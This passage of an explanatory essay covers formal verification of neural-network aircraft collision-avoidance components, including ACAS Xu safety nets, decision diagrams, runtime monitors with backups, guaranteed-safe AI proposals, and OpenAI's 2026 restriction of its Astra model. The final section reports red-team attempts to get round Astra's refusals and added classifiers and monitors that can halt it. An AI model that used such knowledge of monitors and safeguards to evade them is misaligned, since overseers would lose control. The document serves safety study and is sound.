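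They did this for HCAS and VCAS, the simplified horizontal and vertical systems.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Average share that needs no exception | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| **Total** | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

This check can't end in "unknown", because running a network on one input always produces an advisory. The researchers measured an average of 46 microseconds for each VCAS input on an ordinary processor, so checking all 36.5 million grid points one after another would take less than half an hour.

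They argue that this satisfies several objectives in EASA's concept paper. One objective requires a bound on how much worse a model performs on new inputs than on its training data. EASA accepts that the usual statistical bounds are too loose for large networks. Here the combined system makes no errors anywhere on the grid, so the bound is zero. Even a very poor network would pass, because its errors would all become exceptions, but the system would need more memory to store them.

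The memory savings look less impressive when compared with a plain list of advisories for the same system. The study reports reductions of almost three orders of magnitude for HCAS and slightly more than one for VCAS, but these are relative to the 4 GiB table for ACAS Xu, which has far more states than HCAS. A list with a one-byte advisory for each of HCAS's 2.15 million grid points would take 2.05 MiB, less than half the size of the safety net. For VCAS, the list would take 35 MiB instead of 223 MiB.

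Most of the VCAS total comes from the study's format for storing exceptions, which uses about 280 bytes for each one. The study estimates that a more compact format would reduce the total to 20 MiB, slightly smaller than the one-byte list.

For a full system, a plain list would be much larger. The study estimates about 1.2 billion states for each part of ACAS Xu that gets its own network, or 1.2 GB at one byte per state. The safety net would also grow, to about 4.2 million exceptions per part if their share stayed at the HCAS level of 0.35%. The researchers warn that the sizes in their study don't predict those of a production system.

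### Between the grid points

The guarantee covers the rounded inputs, but real aircraft are usually between grid points. HCAS has 41 values for the angle to the intruder. If they are evenly spaced, neighbouring values are 9 degrees apart, and rounding can change the angle by up to 4.5 degrees. For an intruder 10,000 ft away, a 4.5-degree change is a sideways shift of nearly 800 ft, which is more than the 500 ft horizontal threshold for a near-collision.

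Whether this matters for certification depends on how the approved system uses its table, and the two 2026 studies describe this differently. According to Boniol and colleagues, ACAS Xu rounds to the nearest entry. If so, a controller that also rounds will give the same advisories as the approved system between grid points too. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes the original implementations as interpolating (blending the scores of neighbouring entries) and calls its own rounding a deliberate deviation. If the approved system does interpolate, a controller that rounds can give a different advisory for the same encounter, and checking every grid point can't establish that the new advisory is as safe as the old one.

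Damour and colleagues' boxes cover these in-between inputs directly, because their network receives the unrounded values and a proof for a box applies to every point inside it. The verifiers need hours of computation to produce these proofs, and the property still allows any of the advisories at the box's corners. The German researchers leave an extension from points to regions for future work.

### Compressing the table exactly

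Boniol and colleagues compressed the table with a *binary decision diagram* instead of a network. The diagram is a flowchart of yes-or-no tests in which identical parts are merged. For example, a rule might return "yes" if $x$ and $y$ are both true or if $y$ and $z$ are both true. A full tree that tests all three variables has seven tests, but a diagram that starts with $y$ needs only three. If $y$ is false, the answer is "no". Otherwise the diagram tests $x$ and answers "yes" if it is true, and if $x$ is false, it tests $z$ and answers "yes" only if $z$ is true.

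The same idea works for ACAS Xu because one advisory often applies across large regions. The system has five tables, one for each previous advisory, and each contains nearly 90 million states. Boniol and colleagues wrote each state as 30 binary digits, in a code where neighbouring values differ in only one digit, so that neighbouring states would share as many tests as possible. Software then searched for a good order for the tests, and the reordering cut the diagram for one table from 902,180 tests to 483,638.

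| Representation | Size per table | Same advisory as the table at every grid point? |
|---|---|---|
| Original table | 944 MB | Yes |
| Nine neural networks | 0.5 MB | No |
| Networks with a safety net | At least 65 MB | Depends on the safety net |
| Decision diagram | 1.8 to 2.8 MB | Yes |

The five diagrams take 11.9 MB in total, compared with 4.7 GB for the tables. Part of the reduction comes from keeping only the chosen advisory and not the scores. Boniol and colleagues estimate that a fair comparison would count the original table as about 94 MB, still more than 30 times the size of the diagrams. Their 65 MB figure for networks with a safety net comes from Clavière's doctoral thesis, where one of the table's inputs was fixed, so that comparison is approximate.

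They turned the diagrams into ordinary C code and checked it against every entry in the tables. On the slowest of the small computers they tried, the code averaged 7 microseconds to find an advisory, while a neural network took 514. Both times are far below the one second available.

When an exact copy of the table is this small, a designer who wants to match it has little reason to train a network and then prove that the network agrees with the table. The designer can check the copy by comparing every entry, so the verifier's completeness isn't an issue.

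### How often the networks disagree with the table

Boniol and colleagues also measured how well five of the 45 older networks reproduce the table. The networks matched the table in 92 to 99% of states where its advisory is "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70% of states where its advisory is a turn.

An overall average hides this difference because most of the table's advisories are "clear of conflict". For a network of the same shape, Damour and colleagues found 93% agreement across the whole table but 68% at distances below 500 ft. Beyond 10,000 ft, about 95% of the advisories are "clear of conflict", so a program that always gave that answer would agree with the table about 95% of the time at those distances.

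A disagreement isn't necessarily dangerous. Advising a weak left turn instead of a strong one counts as a disagreement, and in the earlier simulations the best set of networks led to about as many near-collisions as the table did. Some of the disagreement may also come from changes to the table after the networks were trained. Still, these rates suggest that a safety net for the older networks would have to cover much of the region where ACAS Xu orders turns.

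### When the approved table violates the property

A decision diagram can also serve as a complete verifier for the table. To check a property, Boniol and colleagues intersected the set of states where it applies with the set where the table gives a forbidden advisory. Any state in the intersection is a counterexample, and if the intersection is empty, the property holds.

Boniol and colleagues checked the ten properties that Katz and colleagues had proposed for the networks, and four of them failed for at least one of the five tables. Properties 3 and 4, which three of the 45 networks violate, hold for all five tables. Property 1, about distant and slow intruders, fails for three tables. This result isn't exactly comparable with the network proofs, because the original property 1 sets a limit on a score and the diagrams contain no scores. Boniol and colleagues must have checked a version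 about advisories instead. They confirmed every counterexample against the original tables.

If the table violates a property, no component can both satisfy that property and agree with the table everywhere, so a designer who required both would reject every candidate, however good the verifier. Damour and colleagues avoid the conflict by taking the table as the requirement. They regard the ten properties as insufficient for certification because nobody has linked them explicitly to the standard. Boniol and colleagues leave open whether the table or the properties should count as the correct description of the system.

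Dropping the scores also limits the diagrams to encounters with a single intruder, because ACAS Xu compares scores across intruders before choosing an advisory when there are several. Boniol and colleagues estimate that storing the scores would take about 15 more bits and make the diagrams much larger. The networks that Damour and colleagues chose do estimate scores, but the box proofs only establish which advisory comes out best for one intruder. They don't show that the scores are accurate enough to combine, so the guarantee doesn't cover several intruders either.

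## When completeness decides whether a component can be deployed

A designer who can store an exact copy of the ACAS Xu table doesn't need a verifier. Most learned components have no approved table behind them, so their designers have to decide whether complete verification is worth its cost. It changes whether a component enters service only if five conditions hold together:

1. The property is true.
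2. The incomplete method can't prove it.
3. The complete method proves it within the budget of time and memory.
4. No cheaper remedy would get the component approved.
5. The approval depends on this proof.

If any of them fails, the decision is the same with either verifier. Let $E$ be the event that all five hold, $V$ the value of deploying the component instead of keeping whatever it would replace, and $C$ the cost of complete verification. The expected net value of complete verification is

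$$P(E)\,V - C.$$

The designer spends $C$ whether or not the verifier finds a proof. Multiplying five probabilities would usually give the wrong $P(E)$, because the conditions are not independent. For example, a property that holds by a thin margin is hard for both methods to prove, so the cases where the incomplete method fails are also the most likely to exhaust the complete method's budget.

In the 100-design example, the complete method proved 20 designs that the incomplete one missed. Suppose each design is for a different product and the last two conditions hold. If the team runs the complete method on all 100, $P(E)$ is 20%, and a run is worthwhile if $V$ is more than five times $C$. If the team runs the incomplete method first and the complete one only on the 60 unknowns, $P(E)$ rises to one in three, and a run is worthwhile if $V$ is more than three times $C$. The formula leaves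 out the value of counterexamples for repair and the danger of waivers, both of which favour the complete method.

The last condition is the hardest to judge. Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) wrote *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* at NASA to inform the American regulator. The paper lists the evidence that a maker of a learned aircraft component should collect, including formal methods, test coverage, data quality, measured performance and traceability. It explicitly leaves open how much evidence is enough, so a designer can't yet tell from it whether one missing proof would get an application rejected.

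### A requirement over many regions

Suppose an authority requires a proof for every one of the 304,000 boxes in the reduced ACAS Xu problem. Suppose also that the property is true in all of them, and that the incomplete method proves each box with probability 99.99%, independently of the others. The expected number of unproved boxes is $304{,}000 \times 0.0001$, or about 30. The probability that the method proves them all is

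$$0.9999^{304{,}000} \approx 6 \times 10^{-14}.$$

If a method fails to prove just one true property in 10,000, the designer will almost certainly reject this good component. To have an even chance of proving every box, the method could miss no more than about one in 440,000. The same calculation applies to complete methods with a time limit. A complete method that timed out on one box in a million would still fail the requirement about a quarter of the time.

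Real failures are unlikely to be independent, because neighbouring boxes contain similar encounters. If failures came in blocks of 30 adjacent boxes, the expected number of unproved boxes would still be about 30, but the chance of having none would rise to 36%.

Even Damour and colleagues' best network still had failed boxes after the complete solvers had finished. Under a rule that requires every box to be proved, the solvers would not have changed the outcome. Without a fallback such as their safety net, proofs for some boxes are of no use until the rest are settled, and a real violation in a single box makes the whole requirement false.

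### Splitting the input region

An incomplete method can often prove a property on small regions that it can't prove on a large one. Julian and Kochenderfer relied on this to analyse simplified collision-avoidance systems. For the vertical system, they divided the altitude difference into 380 segments, the climb rate of the aircraft using the system into 43 and the time until horizontal separation is lost into 40. That gave 653,600 cells, which were smallest where the aircraft were at nearly the same altitude.

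For each cell, they used ReluVal to find which of nine advisories each of the nine networks could give. This took 52.5 million queries and 5.54 hours of processor time, or about 0.4 milliseconds per query. They then advanced the encounter one second at a time, assuming that any advisory possible somewhere in a cell was possible everywhere in it, and recorded every cell the aircraft could reach. They found no reachable near-collision. The set of reachable cells stopped changing 29 seconds after the loss of horizontal separation, so the guarantee has no time limit.

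The analysis of the horizontal system used 74.1 million cells, 14.8 billion queries and 227 hours of processor time. It proved that the aircraft stay at least 1,046 ft apart, about twice the near-collision threshold of 500 ft.

ReluVal is a complete tool, but the analysis built on it is incomplete because it over-approximates both the advisories and the aircraft's motion. A near-collision in the analysis may therefore be impossible in reality. Julian and Kochenderfer couldn't verify the horizontal system when both aircraft flew at the same speed, because the approximation let the intruder come closer than it really could. Smaller cells might fix that, but the property may also be false at equal speeds. They warn that an intruder with at least as much control authority as the own aircraft can chase it into a near-collision.

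This kind of analysis is less strict than requiring a proof for every cell. A loosely bounded cell causes a problem only if it lies on a path to a near-collision, so a designer can use coarse cells where the network's decisions don't affect safety.

The computation needed for splitting rises steeply with the number of inputs. Halving a cell along each of three inputs makes 8 smaller cells, and halving it along five makes 32. For the bearing-life networks, which have at least 400 inputs, it would make at least $2^{400}$. Allowing for uncertainty also adds computation. When Julian and Kochenderfer allowed for position errors of up to 5% of the distance to the intruder, ReluVal took about 100 times as long. They still couldn't prove safety, because in many cells the network could advise either a strong left or a strong right turn, and the analysis had to allow for endless reversals.

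### Tightening the relaxation

A tighter bound can sometimes cost almost nothing. In the vertical system, let $h$ be the intruder's altitude relative to the own aircraft, $v$ the own aircraft's climb rate and $a$ its acceleration. If the intruder flies level, then one second later

$$h' = h - v - \tfrac12 a, \qquad v' = v + a.$$

Julian and Kochenderfer first bounded $h'$ and $v'$ separately. If the intruder is 200 ft above, the own aircraft is level, and the pilot responds to an advisory to descend with an acceleration between $-15.2$ and $-9.2$ ft/s², then $h'$ lies between 204.6 and 207.6 ft, and $v'$ between $-15.2$ and $-9.2$ ft/s. These ranges allow a separation of 207.6 ft together with a descent rate of 9.2 ft/s, which no single acceleration can produce.

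They removed such combinations by adding $v'$ to twice $h'$, which cancels the acceleration:

$$2h' + v' = 2h - v.$$

In the example, the right-hand side is exactly 400, which leaves only the pairs that a real acceleration can produce. For a whole cell, this adds only two inequalities, an upper and a lower bound.

The horizontal system needed a change that took more work. Bounds in terms of distance and angle were too loose, so Julian and Kochenderfer trained networks that take Cartesian coordinates as inputs. A designer who had already fixed the inputs might not have that option. Switching to a tighter verifier is easier. For property 3 of ACAS Xu, moving from zonotopes to approximate star sets added less than a minute of computing.

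### Narrowing the operational design domain

If a verifier can prove the property on only part of the operational design domain, the designer can ask for approval for that part alone.

Julian and Kochenderfer show how much a proof can depend on this choice. They assumed a standard acceleration for each vertical advisory and then let the pilot's actual acceleration differ from it by increasing amounts:

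| Allowed difference (ft/s²) | Smallest vertical separation when horizontal separation is lost | Proved safe? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 390 ft | Yes |
| 2 | 215 ft | Yes |
| 4 | 113 ft | Yes |
| 5 | 101 ft | Yes |
| 6 | 12 ft | No |

A near-collision requires a vertical separation of less than 100 ft, so the proof at 5 ft/s² succeeds by one foot. The proof fails at 6 ft/s², either because a near-collision can occur or because the approximation is too loose. A designer who accepted the 5 ft/s² limit would not need a better verifier. A tighter or complete analysis would be useful only if the designer needed the slightly wider domain it might allow.

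The approval is only useful if operations stay inside the domain it covers. An aircraft's computer can check the aircraft's speed and switch a function off outside the permitted range, but it can't control how sharply a pilot responds. The proof also assumes that the intruder flies level, which nobody aboard the aircraft using the system can ensure. When the system gives no advisory, even the widest proof covers accelerations only up to 8 ft/s², but the table's designers allowed for 10.7 ft/s².

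A domain can also become too narrow to be worth having, as Bak and Tran's proof for very fast aircraft showed.

*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) uses a more selective version of this remedy, reporting safety proofs for 177 regions of an ACAS Xu network's inputs. In 125 of them, the network can't give any wrong advisory, and in the other 52 it can't give certain wrong advisories. An analysis of the whole aircraft can treat these results as contracts that the network is guaranteed to satisfy. Outside the regions there is no contract, so some other part of the system has to guarantee safety.

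### A monitor with a simpler backup

That other part could be a *runtime monitor*, which watches the system in operation and hands control to a simpler controller before the situation becomes unsafe. AVSI's *AFE 87* (2020) examines this design for aircraft. AVSI is an aerospace research institute at Texas A&M University, and the project included members from NASA, the American regulator, and companies such as Airbus and Boeing.

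In this design, the neural network normally controls the function. The monitor receives data from trusted sensors and checks whether the aircraft is approaching the edge of a region that engineers have established as safe. If it is, a switch replaces the network with the backup. Engineers can develop the monitor, the switch and the backup under existing standards such as DO-178C, because none of these three components involves machine learning.

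The network can then behave arbitrarily badly without causing an accident, as long as the backup takes over while it can still recover. The required proof concerns the monitor and the backup, so no property of the network itself meets the fifth condition. The timing of the switch becomes critical. If two aircraft are closing at 400 ft/s and detection and switching take two seconds, the handover has to start with the aircraft 800 ft farther apart than the backup alone would need.

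AVSI gives the example of an autopilot that uses a network to classify images of obstacles. It may be impossible to check during flight whether a classification is correct, but a monitor can check the distance to other aircraft from the positions they broadcast. The aircraft can then stay safe even if the network mislabels an obstacle.

Julian and Kochenderfer tested a smaller intervention of the same kind. When pilots could take up to three seconds to respond, the vertical network kept reversing its advice and near-collisions became reachable. They added a rule that keeps the previous advisory in force whenever the network would reverse a second time. With that rule, they proved that near-collisions don't occur.

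A full backup requires much more than a rule of this sort. AVSI recommends that the monitor meet an assurance level appropriate to the danger of the function it watches. The monitor and backup also need sensors, power and computing that are suitably independent of the network's, and probably redundant hardware. Engineers have to show that the backup is adequate in every foreseeable situation and, if there are several monitors, that simultaneous interventions can't interfere with each other.

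The design works best when a conventional system could already do the job and the network only does it better. If conventional software can't perform the function, there may be no backup to switch to. The remaining option is to monitor the network's internal data during operation and compare it with a reference, but AVSI notes that engineers may find it hard to identify which data to monitor.

A designer can also build the correction into the network. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) describes a method that adjusts a network's outputs whenever they would violate stated constraints. All 36 ACAS Xu networks in the experiment satisfied their constraints after this change, which added some running time. Accuracy falls only where the correct answer conflicts with a constraint. This could happen for ACAS Xu, because Boniol and colleagues found that the approved table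 itself violates some of the standard properties.

### How the remedies change the decision

The next table continues the invented example. One of the 60 undecided designs would be worth 100 units in service, and running the complete method on it costs 5. Approval requires a proof, which the complete method can produce for 20 of the 60. Each row assumes that the designer has tried the remedy in that row and the design is still undecided or only partly usable.

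| Remedy already tried | Value still to gain | Chance that the complete method proves it | Expected gain after cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20 in 60 | 28.3 |
| Splitting, which proved 10 of the 20 | 100 | 10 in 50 | 15.0 |
| Tighter relaxation, which proved 15 of the 20 | 100 | 5 in 45 | 6.1 |
| Narrower domain, which keeps 80% of the value | 20 | 20 in 60 | 1.7 |
| Monitor and backup, which keep 95% of the value | 5 | 20 in 60 | −3.3 |

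Splitting the verification problem into smaller ones and tightening the bounds can resolve inconclusive cases without changing the component, which leaves fewer cases where a complete method would help. Narrowing the operating domain and adding a backup system preserve most of the component's value without the missing proof. Retraining the network to be easier to verify would also reduce the need for a complete method, but may make the network less accurate.

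The order of the rows depends on the numbers. If the narrower domain kept only 10% of the value, the complete method would still be worth 25 units. If the backup cost more to develop than the network was worth, it wouldn't be a cheaper remedy.

### When completeness decides nothing

If the property is false, the designer rejects the component with either method. If it is true by a wide margin, the incomplete method is enough, as it was for nearly all the true properties of the malware classifiers in the 2026 contest. Completeness is also unimportant when there is a fallback that needs few resources, such as the safety net, because an unproved box then doesn't endanger the approval.

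Finally, the network may be too large for either method. AVSI wrote in 2020 that analysing a whole image network with a tool like Reluplex was computationally infeasible, and cited a simple digit classifier with 630,016 ReLUs. Verifiers can now handle some much larger image classifiers, such as VGG16, but only for small changes to single images.

Verifiers still can't handle large language models. These models commonly have billions of parameters and rely on the same attention mechanism as the contest's far smaller vision transformers, whose properties the best tool often could neither prove nor disprove. A sound but incomplete method would return "unknown" for almost any interesting property of the whole model, and a complete search wouldn't finish, so the model would be rejected either way under the rejection rule.

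Verification also requires a formal definition of what such a model must not do, and nobody has one. For ACAS Xu, "never advise a strong turn here" is a statement about five numbers, whereas "never give harmful advice" depends on facts about people and the world that don't appear in the model's inputs or outputs.

### Requiring proof from general AI systems

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of sufficiently dangerous AI systems should have to show that those systems are safe, as makers of aircraft and nuclear plants do. It proposes three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be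 a proof or, where that isn't possible, a bound on the probability of harm.

A verifier can check an AI system's outputs instead of analysing its network. In one scheme, the verifier must approve each output before it can affect the world. For example, a language model might write a program together with a proof that the program is safe, and a short, trusted checker could confirm the proof without examining the model. The rejection rule then applies to single outputs, so an incomplete verifier would only make the system less useful.

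Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, where a human can read and check the whole proof. Ordinary tests and automated attacks are at the lower levels. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where the verifier can report after a finite time how much of the input space remains unexamined. Level 9 requires a sound upper bound on the probability of failure.

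The specification, the world model and the verifier are all hard to build. A specification may have to be stricter than safety requires to be precise, and then even a complete verifier would reject some safe behaviour. Errors in the world model also accumulate. If the model has probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong at each step, a proof covering $n$ steps supports a confidence of only about $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With an error rate of 0.1% and 1,000 steps, that is 37%.

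They also recommend monitoring the system while it runs for signs that the world model is wrong, and having a trustworthy backup for cases where switching off the controller would be dangerous, such as in a moving car. A year later, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) still listed guaranteed safety as a research topic and described formally guaranteed world models as "challenging to construct".

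### "Cannot rule out" at OpenAI

OpenAI applied a similar burden of proof in August 2026, although it had no sound verifier. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that its then-unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

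OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it would also slow development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the evidence behind these steps as "preliminary". Failure to show that the model was below the threshold was enough to restrict it, just as an "unknown" is enough to reject a component.

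A favourable result from capability testing is much weaker evidence than a favourable result from a verifier. A working attack refutes the claim that a model lacks a capability, much as a counterexample refutes a property. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) reports that Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and combined them into working exploits. OpenAI concluded that the model met the Critical threshold. If the testers had found no such attack, Astra might still have been capable of one. OpenAI had assessed an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as below Critical based on what the evaluations and experts found, without a proof covering everything the model could do.

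The consequences differed too. A designer following the rejection rule would have kept Astra out of service once the claim that it was below Critical proved false. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company's rules allow release if safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, and that it began releasing Astra on 3 September. OpenAI now had to support a claim about the safeguards, and it again used tests. In one set of attempts to get round its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of the disallowed requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because some requests still get past the model's refusals, OpenAI added classifiers and monitors that can stop the model while it is working. OpenAI expects them to interrupt some legitimate work by mistake.
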